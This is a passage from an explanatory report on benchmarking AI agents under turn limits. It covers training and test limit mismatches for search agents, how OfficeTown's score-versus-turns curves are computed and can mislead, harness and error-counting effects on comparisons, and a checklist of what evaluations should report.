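|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 22.1 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 48.9 | 44.9 | 39.6 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.3 | 42.4 |

Three of the methods scored 4 to 6 points lower when trained and tested with 32 turns than with 4, while Tree-GRPO scored almost the same. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training on long runs. Their questions also rarely need more than eight searches, so the extra turns offered little benefit.

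The decline wasn't steady, however. Search-R1 scored 37.9% when trained and tested with 16 turns, lower than its score with 32. Differences of a few points may therefore be partly due to variation between training runs.

Agents tested with more turns than they had in training improved by at most about half a point. Testing them with fewer turns could lower their scores much more. Search-R1's score fell by almost half when it was trained with 32 turns and tested with 4, and from 44.3% to 21.0% when it was trained with 8 and tested with 4.

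Zhao and colleagues explain that agents which learned to search more depend more on having enough turns. That fits Search-R1, which averaged 5.4 searches when trained and tested with 32 turns. It doesn't fit IGPO, which averaged only 2.2 searches but lost 5 points under the tight limit, while Tree-GRPO averaged 2.5 and lost 2. (Zhao and colleagues' text gives higher averages than their tables, about 8 searches for both Search-R1 and IGPO.)

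The prompt didn't mention a limit, so nothing in it signaled that the agent should answer before its searches ran out. Stating the limit in the prompt might have prevented some of the loss. In comparisons of published agents, a test limit below the training limit can make a good agent appear very weak.

### Reading a curve of scores against turns

A graph of success against turns lets readers look up the success rate at the turn limit they care about, but that rate depends on how the researchers drew the graph.

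Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *OfficeTown*, tested agents on 406 office tasks from simulated organisations, such as reconciling accounts or designing a mechanical part. (This is not the Wei behind Forge.) Each agent had up to 48 turns, along with limits on time and output tokens. Wei and colleagues ran each task once and used the finished runs to calculate a score for every shorter limit. If run $i$ ended after $n_i$ turns with a final score of $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the score at $T$ turns across $N$ tasks is

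$$S(T) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}[n_i \le T]$$

The last term is 1 if the run had ended by turn $T$ and 0 otherwise. A run that ended on turn 20 with a score of 0.9 therefore adds nothing to the curve at turn 16, even if its draft was almost complete by then. The curve can never fall, because it changes only when a run ends and its score is added.

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra reached a score of 40 within 16 turns, Claude Opus 5.5 within 18, DeepSeek V4-Pro within 22 and Kimi K2.5 within 42. These figures don't show what each agent would have produced if it had been told to finish in 16 turns.

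Zhu and colleagues' device tests show how large the difference can be. They drew one curve that counted a goal only once the agent had chosen to end the run, and another for which they stopped the agent at a given turn and let the simulation continue. At turn 10, the second curve was 19.0 to 44.8 points higher. Many agents carried on after they had done enough, for example after setting an air conditioner that would cool the room in time. The gap may be smaller for office work, because a half-written spreadsheet stays unfinished once the agent stops.

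The two curves and a new set of runs answer different questions:

| Method | A good draft exists at turn $T$, but the run continues | Can the agent plan for $T$? |
|---|---|---|
| Count only runs that ended by turn $T$ | Scores zero | No |
| Stop a recorded run at turn $T$ and score the draft | Gets its full score | No |
| Run the agent again with a limit of $T$ | Gets its full score if the system submits the draft | Yes, if the prompt gives the limit |

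Measuring how an agent behaves under a shorter limit requires new runs. In Gao and Peng's coding experiment, where the agent saw a countdown, Claude solved far more tasks under a tight limit than predicted from its recorded unrestricted runs. Recorded runs are still useful for a rough comparison because using them requires no new runs.

OfficeTown also shows that the loop around a model can matter as much as the model. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 61.9 in Wei and colleagues' own agent program, 48.6 in Pi and 40.7 in OpenCode. The programs used different prompts and tools, and the researchers didn't match their token use, so the scores don't show which difference caused the gap.

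Technical errors can also affect such comparisons. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 62.1 at low reasoning effort and 61.9 at high effort, but Wei and colleagues counted evaluation errors as zeros, and there were 34 at low effort and only 4 at high. Without those tasks, the averages would be about 67.8 and 62.5. The near-tie is therefore misleading, though the adjusted averages don't prove that low effort was better, because the excluded tasks may have been unusually hard or easy.

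### What to report

A published result for a refinement loop should include:

- The turn limit, and what counts as a turn. An OfficeTown turn is one model response and can include several tool calls. If another agent judges the output, its limit matters as well. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), agents judged more accurately with more turns, and the largest gains came at small limits.
- Whether the model knew the limit and could see how many turns were left. For a trained agent, the report should also give the limit used in training.
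- How the researchers scored unfinished runs. They might give them zero or score the latest draft. The number of runs that hit the limit and the number that failed through technical errors belong here too.
- Success by round, with a note on whether the figures come from recorded runs or from new runs under each limit.
- The total cost, including failed runs, retries and judging, with the prices used. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same success rate (79.5% and 79.1%), but Terra cost about 31% as much.
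- A baseline of independent samples at equal cost, selected by the same validator. On a test of research code, Wei and colleagues' system, in which one agent delegates work to another and reviews it, scored 46.4, compared with 40.9 for Codex with the same model. It also used 3.49 times as many tokens, enough for Codex to make three attempts, and the best of those might have scored just as well.
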